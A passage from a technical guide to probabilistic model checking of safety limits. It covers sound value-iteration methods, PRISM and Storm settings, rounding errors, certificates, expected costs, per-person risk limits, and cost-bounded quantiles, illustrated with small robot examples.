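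Kohlen and colleagues give a formula for a number of passes that is always enough. Let η be the smallest non-zero transition probability and I the number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final state. The gap is at most ε after I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉ passes. For the corridor, η = 0.5 and I = 20, which gives about 290 million passes for a gap of 10⁻⁶, or 13 times the number needed. The formula also greatly overestimates the number needed on most models.

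End components can prevent the two sequences from meeting. Suppose the original robot can also wait at the start indefinitely. The equation for the start becomes x₀ = max(x₀, 0, 0.1), and every number from 0.1 to 1 solves it. The lower sequence reaches 0.1 and stays there, while the upper sequence remains at 1.

The checker fixes this by collapsing the end components before the iteration starts. For the maximum probability of harm, it merges each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that leave it. This doesn't change the maximum, because a policy can reach any exit of the component with probability 1 and waiting forever never causes the harm. If a component has no exit and contains no bad state, the checker treats it as safe. For the minimum probability, a policy can avoid harm by staying in a harmless component forever, so the checker merges all such components into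 one safe state. In the collapsed model, every policy eventually reaches a final state, so the two sequences converge to the same value.

Sound value iteration computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of harm from the first k steps of a run. In a Markov chain, let x_s be the probability of reaching harm from state s within k steps, and let y_s be the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. Let v be the highest true probability of harm among the undecided states. The state s that attains v satisfies v ≤ x_s + y_s · v, so v ≤ x_s / (1 − y_s). The largest of these fractions over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on the probability of harm from any of them, and the smallest is a lower bound by the same argument.

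This can save a lot of computation. The earlier robot leaves its state with probability one in ten million per step, and half of those exits lead to harm. After one pass, x = 0.00000005 and 1 − y = 0.0000001, so both bounds equal 0.5, the exact answer. Interval iteration would need about 138 million passes to bring its bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In the corridor, the advantage is small because the last door on the left is much more dangerous than the last door on the right. The interval for the dock is always at least half as wide as it is with interval iteration.

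The extension to MDPs is harder to get right because the best action can depend on the bounds. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode contains a subtle omission, which causes problems on only one of the 78 models in the standard benchmark collection.

Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and Kaminski published in 2020, guesses an upper bound and then tries to prove it:

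1. Run ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have settled.
2. Add a small amount, such as 10⁻⁶, to each value that the graph search has not already fixed.
3. Apply the equations once to these raised values.
4. If no value goes up, accept the raised values as upper bounds. Otherwise keep iterating, and if necessary make a new guess from more precise lower values.

For the original robot, the guess at the start is 0.100001. Applying the equation gives 0.1, which is lower, so the guess is a proven upper bound. In the corridor after 20 passes, the guess for the second-to-last door on the right is 0.000001. Applying the equation gives 0.00000148, which is higher, so the algorithm has to continue.

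The acceptance step relies on the fact that if the equations do not raise the guess, it is an upper bound on the true probabilities. Ordinary value iteration starts below the guess, and applying the equations to two sets of values preserves their order, so value iteration never exceeds the guess. The true probabilities are the limit of value iteration, so they cannot exceed it either. This argument works even if the model contains end components, although the algorithm may still need to collapse them to find a guess that it can prove.

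A checker can also avoid approximation by storing every number as a ratio of two integers. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the fastest exact method in practice is policy iteration with an exact solver for the linear equations. The integers can grow very long during the calculation, which limits the size of the models the checker can handle.

### Settings in PRISM and Storm

Neither tool uses a sound method unless the user asks for one:

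| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Default for MDPs | value iteration, stops at a relative change below 10⁻⁶ | value iteration, precision 10⁻⁶ |
| Sound bounds | `-ii` for interval iteration | `--sound`, which uses optimistic value iteration |
| Exact fractions | `-exact` | `--exact` |

In Storm's Python interface, the user sets the method to `MinMaxMethod.optimistic_value_iteration` before running the query. Using a smaller precision with ordinary value iteration makes an early stop less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the corridor, an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ fails with 19 doors on each side, and a threshold of 10⁻⁹ fails in the same way with 29.

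### The price of soundness and the size of models

For Orchard, the guarantee adds almost no computing time. Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for value iteration, 0.018 seconds for optimistic value iteration and 0.24 seconds for policy iteration. The three methods' results differ by less than 4 × 10⁻⁷.

One small game is weak evidence, but larger comparisons also show no general reason to avoid sound methods. Chatterjee and colleagues draw on the practitioner's guide by Hartmanns and colleagues and its revision, which compare the algorithms across many models. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that variants of value iteration often beat policy iteration, though by less than is commonly believed, and that no algorithm is best on all models. QComp, a competition series for such verification tools, also addressed the issue, and its 2020 report has "correctness" and "precision" in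 the title. Kohlen and colleagues cite that report and the guide as evidence that value iteration is fast enough only with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

The best evidence on how large a model can be checked comes from experiments with mcsta, a model checker in the Modest Toolset. On a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, mcsta ran interval iteration on 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states. Every run brought the bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other in less than ten minutes, excluding the time to build the model and collapse its end components. The benchmarks are not a random sample of safety problems, and a model of the same size with a slow loop like the corridor's could take far longer.

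Under the first section's labels, the probability of reaching a harmful state is available in released tools, with sound bounds, for models with millions of states and sometimes many more.

### Rounding errors

The guarantees above do not account for rounding errors. Suppose a system has two mutually exclusive ways to fail, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. In standard double precision, their sum is 0.30000000000000004, which is above the true value of 0.3 and so is not a valid lower bound on the failure probability. The error is tiny here, but such errors can accumulate over millions of passes.

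Safe rounding prevents rounding errors from invalidating the bounds that interval iteration computes. The processor rounds every result down when it computes the lower sequence and up when it computes the upper one. This makes the interval slightly wider, but it still contains the true value. However, the two sequences may converge more slowly or stop before they are close enough.

Kohlen and colleagues proved an implementation of interval iteration correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They first proved that the method is correct for real numbers. They then replaced each real number with a floating-point number that bounds it from the appropriate side, and derived low-level code. The resulting theorem guarantees that the lower and upper values this code returns enclose the true probability.

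This program matched the speed of two unverified implementations in mcsta, although verified programs are often much slower. The proof does not guarantee that the interval becomes small, but it did in all 49 experiments. The proof also doesn't cover the collapsing step, the program that reads the model, or the code that converts the probabilities to floating-point numbers. A bug in any of these could lead to a correct bound for the wrong model.

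### Certificates

An alternative is to leave the model checker unverified and check each answer separately. Chatterjee and colleagues have Storm output a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result. This also protects against ordinary programming mistakes and errors in external software, such as commercial linear programming solvers. During development, invalid certificates helped them find bugs in their own code.

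The certificate for an upper bound on the probability of harm contains one number per state. The checking program applies the equations once, in exact fractions, and confirms that no number goes up. Optimistic value iteration uses the same acceptance test. In the corridor, the certificate could include 0.5 for the dock, 0.75 for the last door on the left, and 0.25 for the last door on the right. The program can confirm the numbers with 41 comparisons, while interval iteration needs 22 million passes to approximate them.

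A certificate for a lower bound must show more than one for an upper bound. Suppose someone claims that the earlier robot, which can wait at the start, has a maximum probability of harm of at least 1. The equation for the start does not rule this out, since waiting preserves any value. The certificate must therefore also give each state a distance to harm and show that the actions supporting the claimed probability make progress towards harm. Waiting makes no progress, so the claim fails. A safety claim such as "at most 0.05 under every policy" requires only an upper bound, so the simpler certificate is enough.

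The experiments used 447 benchmark instances, with a 15-minute time limit and 16 GB of memory. Exact policy iteration and one variant of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of them. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. When a certificate is invalid, the reported probability may still be correct, but the certificate does not prove it. The best variant combined safe rounding with smoothing, in which each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the result of the equation.

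Certification typically multiplied the running time by at most 2 for exact policy iteration and by between 1.5 and 4 for interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. An independent checking program, verified in Isabelle, usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and it spent much of that time reading the files. Certificates currently cover smaller models than the verified version of interval iteration, but they can also confirm results from unverified algorithms.

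In a Markov chain, the probability of reaching harm is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end at their first harmful state, so a set of these paths proves a violation if their probabilities add up to more than the limit. In the corridor, the direct path from the dock to the staircase has probability 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough to disprove a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Disproving a limit of 0.4 would take an enormous number of paths. Path abstraction makes such sets manageable by replacing many paths through a part of the chain with single transitions. In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, Hartmanns and Modderman (2026) proved in Isabelle that this preserves the probability of reaching the chosen states. Their proof covers a mathematical description of the algorithm, which has not yet been turned into an efficient program.

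### Very small probabilities

A precision of 10⁻⁶ can be too coarse for checking safety limits, since some limits are lower than that. Suppose that at each step a machine causes harm with probability 10⁻⁹, shuts down safely with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues. Its probability of ever causing harm is almost exactly 10⁻⁸.

Ordinary value iteration with an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ stops after the first pass and returns 10⁻⁹. This result is within 10⁻⁶ of the true probability but ten times too low, so the machine would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Interval iteration with the same absolute precision stops after 132 passes with a lower bound of about 10⁻⁸ and an upper bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. These bounds are sound but too far apart to show whether the machine meets a limit of 10⁻⁷.

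A relative error bound requires the gap to be small in proportion to the probability. With a relative error of 10⁻⁶, interval iteration has to shrink the gap to about 10⁻¹⁴, which takes 306 passes. The added precision takes little extra computation here because the machine soon shuts down. In a slowly converging model like the corridor, the same improvement could take many millions of additional passes.

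Chatterjee and colleagues required a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶ between the upper and lower bounds in every state, while Kohlen and colleagues stopped at an absolute difference of 10⁻⁶. Verifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour with an absolute criterion requires a precision well below 10⁻⁹. A relative criterion cannot work for a probability of exactly zero, because no positive upper bound is close to zero in relative terms. The graph search identifies states with zero probability beforehand, so the iteration can skip them.

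For limits as low as 10⁻¹⁷, users should query the probability of failure directly instead of subtracting the probability of success from 1. Double precision can store 10⁻¹⁷, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1, so the subtraction would give a failure probability of 0.

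## Expected accumulated cost and separate limits for several people

A probability of harm is a special case of an expected cost, where the cost is 1 the first time a run enters a harmful state and 0 at every other step. Costs can also represent how severe the harm is, and a model can have several costs, such as one for each person the system might injure.

### Which costs to count

PRISM and Storm both write expected costs with the operator `R`. The expression in brackets determines which costs count.

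| Expected cost | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| until the goal | `F "goal"` | `F "goal"` |
| in the first k steps | `C<=k` | `C<=k` |
| discounted | `C{discount=0.9}` | since version 1.11.0 |
| long-run average per step | `S`, Markov chains only | `LRA`, also for MDPs |

The expected cost accumulated until the goal is reached suits tasks that end. For the robot, this cost lies between 7.6 and 10, depending on the policy. Volk and colleagues gave each round of the Orchard game a cost of 1 and found that a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose.

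A step bound suits a system that runs for a fixed time, but it can leave out costs incurred just after the deadline. The query `R{"cost"}min=? [ C<=1 ]` returns 0 for the robot, because on the risky route the robot incurs the cost in its second step.

Discounting with factor d multiplies the cost of step i by dⁱ, counting from 0. With d = 0.9, the safe route still costs 10 and the risky route costs 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84. An injury in step 50 counts about half a percent as much as the same injury in step 0, so a discounted limit is a poor way to restrict late harm.

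The long-run average suits systems that never stop. If the robot went back to the start after each trip, the safe route would cost 10 every two steps and the risky route 7.6 every three, which gives averages of 5 and about 2.53 per step. Part of that difference arises only because the risky route takes longer.

PRISM also has `C` without a bound, which adds up the costs of the whole infinite run, and `I=k`, which gives the expected value of a quantity such as a queue length at step k. Storm has `I=k` as well.

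### When the robot may never arrive

PRISM treats the expected cost until a goal as infinite if the probability of reaching the goal is below 1. Suppose the robot breaks down permanently with probability 0.001 after incurring the cost of the clear road. The expected cost of reaching the goal by the risky route is then infinite, although no run costs more than 40. The unbounded `C` still returns 7.6, because a broken robot incurs no further costs.

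Neither answer is very useful in a specification. The modeller can instead treat a breakdown as an end of the run and give it a cost. With `F ("goal" | "broken")` and a breakdown cost of 500, the risky route has an expected cost of 7.6 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 500 = 8.05. Alternatively, the modeller can set a separate limit on the probability of a breakdown, which is 0.0009 for this route. Averaging only over the runs that reach the goal gives a conditional expectation, which requires other algorithms.

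The convention has a stronger effect on universal queries. If the robot can wait at the start indefinitely, it never arrives under at least one policy, so the maximum expected cost is infinite and no finite upper limit holds.

Waiting also causes trouble for the minimum. Let x_s be the lowest expected cost from state s. It is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere

x_s = min over actions α of [ cost(s, α) + Σ_{s′} P(s, α, s′) · x_{s′} ].

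If waiting has zero cost, the equation for the start becomes x₀ = min(x₀, 10, 7.6). Value iteration that starts at 0 stays at 0, but the true minimum is 7.6, because a robot that waits forever has infinite cost by convention. Checkers avoid this error by first merging states that a policy can cycle among at zero cost.

### Finding an upper bound to start from

Interval iteration needs a starting value above the true one. For a probability, 1 is always high enough, but an expected cost has no such upper bound unless it is discounted. If no step costs more than 40 and the discount factor d is 0.9, the total is at most 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400.

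In the corridor model with 19 doors on each side, let every departure from the dock cost 1. The robot gets through all the doors with probability 2⁻¹⁹ on each attempt, so it departs 524,288 times on average. After 10,000 passes, value iteration from below gives an expected cost of only about 3,300, and there is no way to tell from that value how far it is below the correct one.

*Sound Value Iteration* describes the usual solution, which is to bound the expected number of visits to each state with graph algorithms. If, under every policy, each visit to a state has probability at least p of being the last, the expected number of visits is at most 1/p. Multiplying each state's bound by its highest cost and summing the results gives a safe starting value. For the dock, p is 2⁻¹⁹ and the bound is exact, but in larger models the bound can be far too high, which makes interval iteration take longer.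 The paper's own method, described in the previous section, needs no starting value.

### Negative costs

Some models need both positive and negative costs, for example when a robot uses energy on the road and regains it at a charger. PRISM requires non-negative values for everything except `I=k`. When a user asked about heating and cooling (Mark (2017), *Negative reward*, PRISM's user forum), Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, suggested putting gains and losses into separate cost structures and subtracting one expected value from the other. This works for a Markov chain that reaches its target with probability 1.

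Subtracting expected income from expected cost does not work for an MDP, because the two values may come from different policies. Suppose the safe route also earns the robot 5. The lowest expected cost is 7.6, on the risky route, and the highest expected income is 5, on the safe one. Subtracting gives 2.6, but the lowest net cost any policy achieves is 5. When another user asked in 2022, Parker replied that mixed signs are harder to handle in MDPs.

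When costs can be positive or negative, a minimum expected cost may not exist. Suppose that before leaving, the robot can bet one euro on a fair coin as often as it likes, on unlimited credit. A policy of stopping once it is 1,000 euros ahead reaches that target with probability 1. The same is true for any larger target, so the expected net cost has no lower limit, even though each bet has an expected value of zero. To follow such a policy, the robot must also keep track of its net winnings, which can take infinitely many values.

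Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* how to detect such situations in polynomial time. They proved that the lowest expected cost to a target can be computed in polynomial time for arbitrary integer costs, so only tool support is missing here.

### Why an expectation needs no memory

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on each other. If the robot has already accumulated cost c, its expected total is c + 10 on the safe route and c + 7.6 on the risky route. Since c appears in both totals, it doesn't affect which route is better. The checker therefore needs only one number per state, the expected remaining cost, and some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal.

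Most other risk quantities lack this property. Suppose the robot wants to maximise the probability that its total cost is at most 12. If it has accumulated no cost so far, the safe route succeeds with probability 1 and the risky route with probability 0.9. If it has already accumulated a cost of 5, the safe route always fails, while the risky route still succeeds with probability 0.9. The best action in a state therefore depends on the cost accumulated so far, so the checker must compute a value for every combination of state and accumulated cost.

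Linearity also lets a checker treat any fixed weighting of several costs, such as injuries and delays, as a single expected cost.

### One limit for each person

To limit each person's risk, the modeller can give each person either a cost structure that adds 1 when they are injured or a label that marks the states in which they have been injured.

A universal query then splits into one query per person, because every policy meets all the limits exactly when every policy meets the first limit, every policy meets the second, and so on. A hundred people require a hundred ordinary queries, each with the same guarantees as before. PRISM can number the cost structures, so a user can write a single query with `R{c}` and have PRISM repeat it for c from 1 to 100.

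An existential query does not split. Imagine a delivery robot that must drive through either Ann's street or Ben's. It injures Ann with probability 0.02 in her street and Ben with probability 0.02 in his. The limit is 0.015 for each of them. Some policy meets Ann's limit, and some policy meets Ben's, but neither of the two deterministic policies meets both. The combined question is a multi-objective query:

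```
multi(P<=0.015 [ F "ann_hurt" ], P<=0.015 [ F "ben_hurt" ])
```

The answer is yes, because a robot that tosses a fair coin exposes Ann and Ben to a risk of 0.01 each. Each trip puts one of them at risk, so only a random choice can divide that trip's risk between them. The robot must toss the coin again for every trip, because if the manufacturer tossed it once and installed the result, either Ann or Ben would face a risk of 0.02 on every later trip.

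If the user replaces Ann's limit with `Pmin=?`, the checker returns the lowest risk for Ann that Ben's limit allows. Here that risk is 0.005, because the robot can use Ben's street three quarters of the time. If the user leaves both limits open, the checker returns the Pareto curve, the set of risk combinations in which no one's risk can fall without someone else's rising. For Ann and Ben, the curve is the straight line from (0.02, 0) to (0, 0.02).

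### Checking several limits with weighted sums

PRISM's default method comes from Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*. For upper limits on risk, it works as follows:

1. Give each person a weight and find the policy with the lowest weighted sum of risks. By linearity, this is a single-cost problem.
2. If the weighted sum of the limits is below this minimum, no policy can meet them, and the answer is no.
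3. Otherwise, calculate each person's risk under the policy just found and add this combination to a list.
4. If a mixture of the listed combinations meets every limit, the answer is yes. If not, choose weights for which the limits have a lower weighted sum than every listed combination, and start again.

With equal weights of 0.5, both streets give Ann and Ben a weighted sum of 0.01. The limits have a weighted sum of 0.015, which is higher, so this round does not rule them out. Suppose the checker picks Ann's street and lists (0.02, 0). It then puts all the weight on Ann and finds Ben's street, (0, 0.02). An equal mixture of the two gives (0.01, 0.01), which meets the limits. The resulting policy makes one random choice at the start and then follows one of the deterministic policies on the list. If the limits were 0.009 each, the first round would have ruled them out, because their weighted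 sum would be below 0.01.

The original approach used linear programming, which takes polynomial time. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) pointed out that any routine for optimising weighted sums would be enough to approximate the curve. Forejt and colleagues found that their version, which used value iteration, was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large.

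Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the model and the number of objectives, though it was usually small in the benchmarks. Limits on each person's probability of injury require more computation, because the checker must count each person's injury only once. To do this, the method adds one bit per person to the state, which can multiply the number of states by up to 2ⁿ for n people. Ending the run at the first injury avoids most of this growth. So does limiting the expected number of times each person is injured, because the checker can then count repeated injuries.

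When a query has no time limit, the method also requires the expected costs to have either all upper bounds or all lower bounds. A query therefore can't combine a limit of at most 100 units of energy with a requirement of at least 20 deliveries, because the weighted sum would have mixed signs. Limits on probabilities can be combined with either kind of bound because the checker can reverse them.

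Released tools support multi-objective queries, but PRISM does not support interval iteration for them, so its answers are not sound. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, describe an approach that keeps two regions, one containing only combinations that some policy achieves and one containing every such combination. If each weighted optimisation comes with a guaranteed bound, the exact set of achievable combinations lies between the two regions, and the answer is reliable for any limits inside the first region or outside the second.

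Quatmann and Katoen's prototype, built on Storm, can also combine long-run averages with one-off costs. In a small example, one policy has a long-run average of 4 and an expected one-off cost of 2, while another has an average of 3 at no cost. Choosing randomly between them can achieve any point on the line between these two results. Since version 1.11.0, Storm can export the policies it finds for multi-objective queries, so users can check them separately.

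### A lottery that harms one person in 100

Individual limits can all be met by a system that is certain to injure somebody. The following Markov chain goes through 100 people in order and harms exactly one of them, each with the same probability:

```
dtmc

module lottery
  i   : [1..100] init 1;   // person whose turn it is
  hit : bool init false;   // true once person i is harmed
  [] !hit & i<100 -> 1/(101-i):(hit'=true)
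                   + (100-i)/(101-i):(i'=i+1);
  [] !hit & i=100 -> (hit'=true);
  [] hit -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F (hit & i=37) ]` returns 0.01, the risk to person 37, and the corresponding query for each other person returns the same value. The query `P=? [ F hit ]` returns 1, because somebody is certain to be harmed. The system therefore satisfies a specification that limits each person's risk to 1%, but violates one that also limits the probability of harming anybody to 5%.

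The individual risks add up to the expected number of victims, which is 1 here. This sum does not answer the second question, because it is also 1 both for a system that harms each person independently with probability 0.01 and for one in which a single accident with probability 0.01 harms everyone.

| | Lottery | Independent harm | Common accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
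| Expected number of victims | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one victim | 1 | 0.634 | 0.01 |
| Probability of 100 victims | 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.01 |

The third row needs a label for states in which anyone has been harmed, and the fourth needs a variable that counts the victims. Limiting only the quantity in the third row would favour the common accident, while limiting only the one in the fourth would favour the lottery.

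The individual risk of 0.01 also holds only at the start. Once the first 98 people have been spared, each of the last two has a risk of 0.5. PRISM can look for such moments with a filter, which evaluates a query in many states at once. `filter(max, P=? [ F (hit & i=100) ], !hit)` returns 1, because person 100 is certain to be harmed if everyone else has been spared. The lottery would therefore violate a limit that must hold throughout the run.

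If the controller chooses the victim, the model becomes an MDP. The maximum risk to each person is then 1, so any limit below 1 that must hold under every policy fails. A multi-objective query with 100 limits of 0.01 can be satisfied, but only by a policy that chooses uniformly at random. To confirm this, the method of weighted sums must find all 100 deterministic policies, since leaving one out would push somebody else's risk above 0.01. The limits also lie exactly on the Pareto curve, where a tiny numerical error can change the answer. No policy can meet limits of 0.0099 each. `Pmin=? [ F hit ]` still returns 1, so no policy can avoid harming somebody.

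All of these queries refer to people through the model's variables. If a 101st person lives next to the system but the modeller has left them out, `P=? [ F (hit & i=101) ]` returns 0 because `i` never takes the value 101. The model checker reports no error, and the calculated risk to this person meets any limit on individual risk. Adding a variable for them would help only if some transition could change it, and to write that transition the modeller would need to know how the system might harm them and how often.

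A model checker can still bound the risk to people whom the model does not list individually, if the model represents the events that could harm them. If a single label covers every collision with a pedestrian, and the probability of such a collision is at most 0.001, then no pedestrian's risk of being hit exceeds 0.001. The label does not show how the risk is divided among pedestrians.

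## Cost budgets and quantiles

The robot's owner cannot tell from an expected cost of 7.6 how often a trip will exceed a budget of 10. The risky route exceeds it one time in ten, and the safe route never does. A specification can limit such overruns by setting a budget b and a minimum probability of finishing within it.

Cost-bounded reachability is the probability that a run reaches the goal with an accumulated cost of at most b. In an MDP, it has a highest and a lowest value over all policies. Volk and colleagues show how to write the query in Storm, with the budget after the name of the cost:

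```
Pmax=? [ F{"cost"}<=10 "goal" ]
```

For the robot, this returns 1, and the same query with `Pmin` returns 0.9. The values change at budgets of 4, 10 and 40:

| Budget | Always safe | Always risky | Highest over all policies | Lowest over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 to 39 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

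As in the previous section, the best action can depend on the cost so far. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016), some optimal policy is deterministic and uses only the current state and the cost so far.

A run can also stay within its budget without finishing. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the robot breaks down with probability 0.001 after incurring the cost of the clear road. On the risky route, it then finishes within a budget of 10 with probability 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.8991 and exceeds the budget with probability 0.1. A specification has to state whether the remaining 0.0009, the probability of breaking down within budget, counts as a failure. The difference between not finishing and exceeding the budget is larger for universal queries. If the robot may wait at the start forever, its lowest probability of finishing is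 0 at every budget, even though waiting costs nothing.

### The smallest sufficient budget

Designers often know the probability they need and want to find the budget. A quantile query returns the smallest budget b for which the probability of finishing within b passes a given threshold. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gave the first algorithms for such queries on MDPs. The problem came from operating-systems researchers in Dresden, who wanted to know, for example, the shortest time within which a process gets a lock in at least 90% of cases.

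For a fixed policy and a threshold of "at least α", the quantile is the value-at-risk at level α. An MDP has two versions:

- The existential quantile is the smallest b for which some policy finishes within b with probability at least α. It equals the lowest VaR that any policy achieves.
- The universal quantile is the smallest b for which every policy does so. It equals the highest VaR under any policy.

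The robot's quantiles follow from the table of budgets:

| Required probability of finishing | Existential quantile | Universal quantile |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 4 | 10 |
| at least 0.9 | 4 | 10 |
| above 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| exactly 1 | 10 | 40 |

Changing "at least 0.9" to "above 0.9" raises the existential quantile from 4 to 10, because the risky route finishes within 4 with probability exactly 0.9. A specification that gives only the number 0.9 is therefore ambiguous.

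A quantile can be infinite. In the Orchard game, the players win with probability at most 0.6314 however long they play, so no number of rounds gives them a 70% chance. Volk and colleagues computed the highest probability of winning within k rounds for every k from 0 to 40, using one query per value. The probability is 0 for k below 16, because there are 16 pieces of fruit and the players pick at most one per round.

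Computing an existential quantile also solves a universal query. If 10 is the smallest budget at which some policy finishes with probability above 0.9, then 9 is the largest budget at which every policy finishes with probability at most 0.9. *Energy-Utility Quantiles* (Baier, Daum and colleagues, 2015) lists such equivalences in groups of four, so an algorithm for one query in a group also solves the other three.

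### Adding a cost counter

The classical way to compute cost-bounded reachability is to make the cost so far part of the state. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) defines the new states as pairs (s, v), where s is a state of the original model and v is the cost so far. The counter v runs from 0 to the budget b and has one extra value for "over budget". An action of cost w moves it from v to v + w, or to the extra value if the sum exceeds b.

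A PRISM user can write the counter by hand. For the robot and a budget of 10, the value 11 stands for "over budget":

```
module robot
  s : [0..3]  init 0;
  c : [0..11] init 0;   // cost so far
  [safe]    s=0 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+10,11));
  [risky]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [clear]   s=1 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+4,11));
  [blocked] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+40,11));
  [done]    s=3 -> true;
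endmodule
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F s=3 & c<=10 ]` returns 1, and the `Pmin` version returns 0.9. These are ordinary reachability queries, so interval iteration gives sound bounds for them, and a memoryless policy on the enlarged model is optimal.

The disadvantage is that the counter can make the model much larger. The robot with its counter has up to 4 × 12 = 48 states, of which only six can occur. A model with a million states and a budget of 1,000 could grow to about a billion states. To find a quantile, the user also has to guess a large enough budget before building the model.

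### Solving one budget at a time

Costs are never negative, so the remaining budget cannot rise during a run. A checker can therefore solve the model for a remaining budget of 0, then 1, then 2, and reuse the earlier results. Let x_s(r) be the highest probability of finishing from state s with a remaining budget of r. It is 1 at the goal if r is at least 0, and it is 0 everywhere if r is negative. In every other state,

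x_s(r) = max over actions α of Σ_{s′} P(s, α, s′) · x_{s′}(r − cost(s, α)).

An action with a positive cost leads to a smaller remaining budget, for which the checker already has the answer. Only zero-cost actions make a value depend on other values at the same budget. If these actions can form loops, the checker has to solve an ordinary reachability problem for each budget, which again requires finding the smallest solution of the equations. Otherwise, it can calculate each value directly, as with a limit on the number of steps, and only rounding causes errors.

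For the robot, the value of the clear road becomes 1 at a budget of 4 and that of the blocked road at 40. The value of the start is

x₀(r) = max(x₃(r − 10), 0.9 · x₁(r) + 0.1 · x₂(r)).

The probability of finishing within the budget is 0 for budgets up to 3, 0.9 for budgets from 4 to 9, and 1 from 10 onwards. A search for the smallest budget with a probability above 0.9 therefore stops at 10, after solving the model for 11 budgets (0 to 10). Before searching, the checker computes the probability of finishing with no limit on the cost. If that probability is too low, the quantile is infinite and no search is needed.

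Ummels and Baier put all budgets into a single linear program with one variable for each pair of a state and a budget. Baier and colleagues split this program into one small problem per budget and added the method to PRISM 4.1. In one test, ten processes in a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. The model has 1,023 states, and under the best policy the ring needs 117 steps to reach one token with probability at least 0.99. The single linear program took more than three hours, while the new method took 0.14 seconds. With 15 processes and 32,767 states, the linear program exceeded a 12-hour limit, while the new method found the answer of 270 steps in 11.4 seconds.

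The budget-by-budget method also saves memory. If no single action costs more than w, the equations for each budget use only values from budgets at most w units smaller, so the checker can discard older values. For the robot, w is 40. In a model where each action costs 0 or 1, the checker needs to keep only one earlier set of values.

Hartmanns, Junges, Katoen and Quatmann extended the idea to several costs in a 2018 paper and its journal version, *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020). A cost epoch is one combination of remaining budgets, such as 3 units of energy and 5 minutes. The checker orders the epochs so that any action that uses energy or time leads to an epoch it has already solved. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes this method as a series of checks on a model much smaller than the one with counters.

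With cost epochs, the checker doesn't have to store the full model with all its counters, but it still has to solve every relevant epoch. Two budgets of 100 allow 101² = 10,201 epochs, and three allow more than a million. The method is therefore most useful for one or two costs with moderate budgets.

### Models with hundreds of millions of states

The largest published runs here come from the same group in Dresden. Klein, Baier and colleagues (2016), in *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, extended PRISM with cost-bounded reachability and with quantile computation on decision diagrams. They compared this version with their earlier one, which stores every state separately, on a computer with 384 GB of memory. The times below are the fastest for each model and exclude building it:

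| Model | States | Budgets solved | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ring, 18 processes | 262,143 | 392 | 54 seconds | separate states |
| Job scheduling, 5 processes | 6.1 million | 302 | 4.8 minutes | separate states |
| Job scheduling, 6 processes | 44 million | 416 | 63 minutes | decision diagrams |
| Leader election, 9 processes | 168 million | 279 | 95 minutes | decision diagrams |
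| Energy-aware server | 442 million | 1,476 | 47 minutes | decision diagrams |

The number of states predicts the running time poorly. The token ring has by far the fewest states, but analyzing it with decision diagrams took at least 35 minutes. The server model has 442 million states, but its structure is so regular that they fit into a diagram with 37,674 nodes after the program reordered the variables. Without reordering, the diagram had 140,556 nodes, and it took 61 minutes to compute the smallest amount of energy with which the server, in 95% of cases, keeps the share of time without lost data packets above a given level.

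Klein and colleagues use ordinary value iteration for actions with zero cost. If these actions form loops, value iteration can stop too early and leave the probability for one budget too low, and the error carries over to all larger budgets. The computed quantile can then be wrong, with no warning to the user. These runs are good evidence that the method can handle large models, but their results are not sound for models with zero-cost loops.

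### What the released tools contain

Klein and colleagues reported in 2016 that standard PRISM could handle limits on the number of steps but not on other costs, and that they were working with PRISM's developers to merge their extension. The counter shown above works without the extension, so users of standard PRISM can compute cost-bounded reachability as long as the enlarged model fits into memory.

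Storm supports cost-bounded reachability directly. Its page on properties does not list quantiles, but its public source code implements them for Markov chains and MDPs. According to Storm's list of publications, the release also includes a substantial part of the features from both papers on cost epochs. Under the first section's labels, both quantities are therefore available in a released tool, although quantiles are poorly documented.

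In a quantile formula, the user replaces the budget with an unknown B:

```
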